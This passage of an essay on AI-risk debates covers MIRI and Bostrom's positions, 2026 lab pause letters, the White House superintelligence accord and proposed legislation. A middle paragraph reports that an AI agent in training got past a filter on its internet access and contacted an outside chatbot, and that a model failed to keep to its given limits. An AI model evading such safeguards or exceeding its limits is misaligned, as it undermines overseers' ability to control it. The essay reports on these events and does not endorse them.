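### The founders go separate ways

By then the people who had made the original argument disagreed about what to do.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had barred it from raising money or hiring since 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In its closing notice, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". The closure is therefore weak evidence of how people regarded FHI's ideas, which had reached the Bletchley summit five months earlier.

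MIRI, whose founders had wanted in 2000 to build superintelligence themselves, announced in January 2024 that it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time and would put policy and communication first. That May, it said its communications strategy aimed "to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide".

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Their argument depended less than Bostrom's on programmers giving an AI a badly chosen goal. Their main point was that companies grow AI systems by training them and can't choose or even inspect the goals that result.

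Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed that nobody should own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI staff later drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of training and track AI chips. The staff accepted that the treaty would be costly for industry and financial markets but thought a race to build superintelligence would be worse.

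Bostrom moved in the opposite direction in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), writing that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette" and comparing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In this analogy, the condition stands for ageing and everything else people die of.

A simple version of his calculation assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live, and that a friendly superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. If p is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it increases life expectancy when

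(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%.

That argument seems to justify almost any gamble because it compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Developers could also wait a year. Roughly 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so most people would still be alive to benefit. If p is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile on this measure when it reduces the risk by more than about half a percentage point. Bostrom advised "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to a very capable system and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

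The paper deliberately counts only people who are alive now, so it doesn't show that Bostrom had abandoned his earlier view. His 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two answers differ mostly because of whose lives he counts, so a longtermist can accept all the arithmetic in the newer paper and still want to wait.

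Bostrom and MIRI also disagree about the probability that AGI would lead to disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain with current methods. If they are right, the probability is above 97% and even Bostrom's simple calculation favours not building AGI. If the probability is 20%, a halt of several decades would by his reckoning lose billions of lives, since a large share of the people now alive would die before the halt ended.

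### Companies ask someone to slow them down

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist.

Employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that they were asking for preparation for a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself. Someone who thought the current pace was fine could sign, provided they wanted it to be possible to slow down.

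The signatories explained that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever its rival does, each company does better by racing, so both race and end up with 1. An enforceable agreement to slow down would get each company 3.

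If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people at the company that built it, so a company would gain nothing by racing even if its rivals held back. Executives who cite the dilemma must think that the winner has a fair chance of surviving, or at least that their rivals think so.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions, for their slowness, to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree. On 12 September he published another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei still wasn't offering to stop while others continued, so the proposal fits the February policy change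 better than it might seem to.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

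On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced that it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests hadn't reliably kept to the limits it was given.

These pauses are some evidence against the fear that competition makes stopping impossible. They also support Kevin Kelly's view that people will correct machines that misbehave, since OpenAI noticed the problem and could still act. But the company chose when to pause and will decide when the safeguards are good enough, and its rivals didn't have to pause.

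### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives attended without signing, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page accord calls for four layers of checks, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) sets out. A company should have controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including controls to keep the models from hacking into systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee it all.

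A safety engineer would recognise the separate layers of inspection, and the clause about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's break-ins. But none of the four layers requires a company to stop at any level of capability, and no public regulator has to approve anything. A company could follow them perfectly and still build a superintelligence as fast as it liked, provided its auditor and board were satisfied.

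Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Lawyers at Arnold & Porter thought it might still have legal effects. Regulators could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, customers could write the four layers into contracts, and courts could come to see them as ordinary care. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

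### Two meanings of superintelligence

Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's stated reason, according to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, is that today's most advanced systems go well beyond what people imagined when they coined the older term.

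For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines it as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for a given set of human-defined objectives. A program that recommends films meets this definition but falls far short of Bostrom's. The best models of 2026 don't meet Bostrom's either, if Amodei was right in November that they couldn't yet build their own successors.

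| | Bostrom | The 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | An intellect far better than people at almost everything | Any system the law already calls artificial intelligence |
| Whether it existed in 2026 | No | Yes, for decades |
| Why the term matters | It marks the point at which people may lose control | It is meant to convey the technology's promise and progress |

The legal definition is also based on the assumption that people define the objectives. Bostrom's paperclip machine fits the definition because somebody gave it its goal, but a network that develops its own goal during training, which Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, fits less well.

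According to Shamik, in *'Accuracy in language'*, Trump first suggested the new name to calm fears that industry leaders had raised. Bostrom had used the word for the most dangerous kind of AI, but it was now meant as a reassuring name for AI in general. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump said at the signing that whoever wins super intelligence wins, and that there would probably be no second place. Bostrom had also thought that the first superintelligence might decide everything, but he saw this as a reason for care.

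Other politicians still used "superintelligence" in a sense closer to the old one than to the order's definition, which includes spam filters. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed to ban superintelligence six days before the accord.

The order gave Trump's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition of artificial intelligence, though only Congress can adopt it. The wording matters because any law that now uses the term could then cover more systems, or far fewer.

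### After the accord

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on risks to banks, power, water and transport, among other things. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes the question of whether companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would be a step towards the compulsory reporting that safety engineers recommend. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress's authority.

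In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two, the poll can't show how many voters were worried about losing control of AI. Many may have been thinking about electricity bills, since voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

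The FRONTIER Act is the bill closest to the old argument. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Trahan was reworking. It would leave stricter state laws in place and require companies to report more safety incidents. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which is the process Good described in 1965.

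Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November. The Democrats' new majorities are at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses, so the Democrats can't pass the bill without Republican votes.
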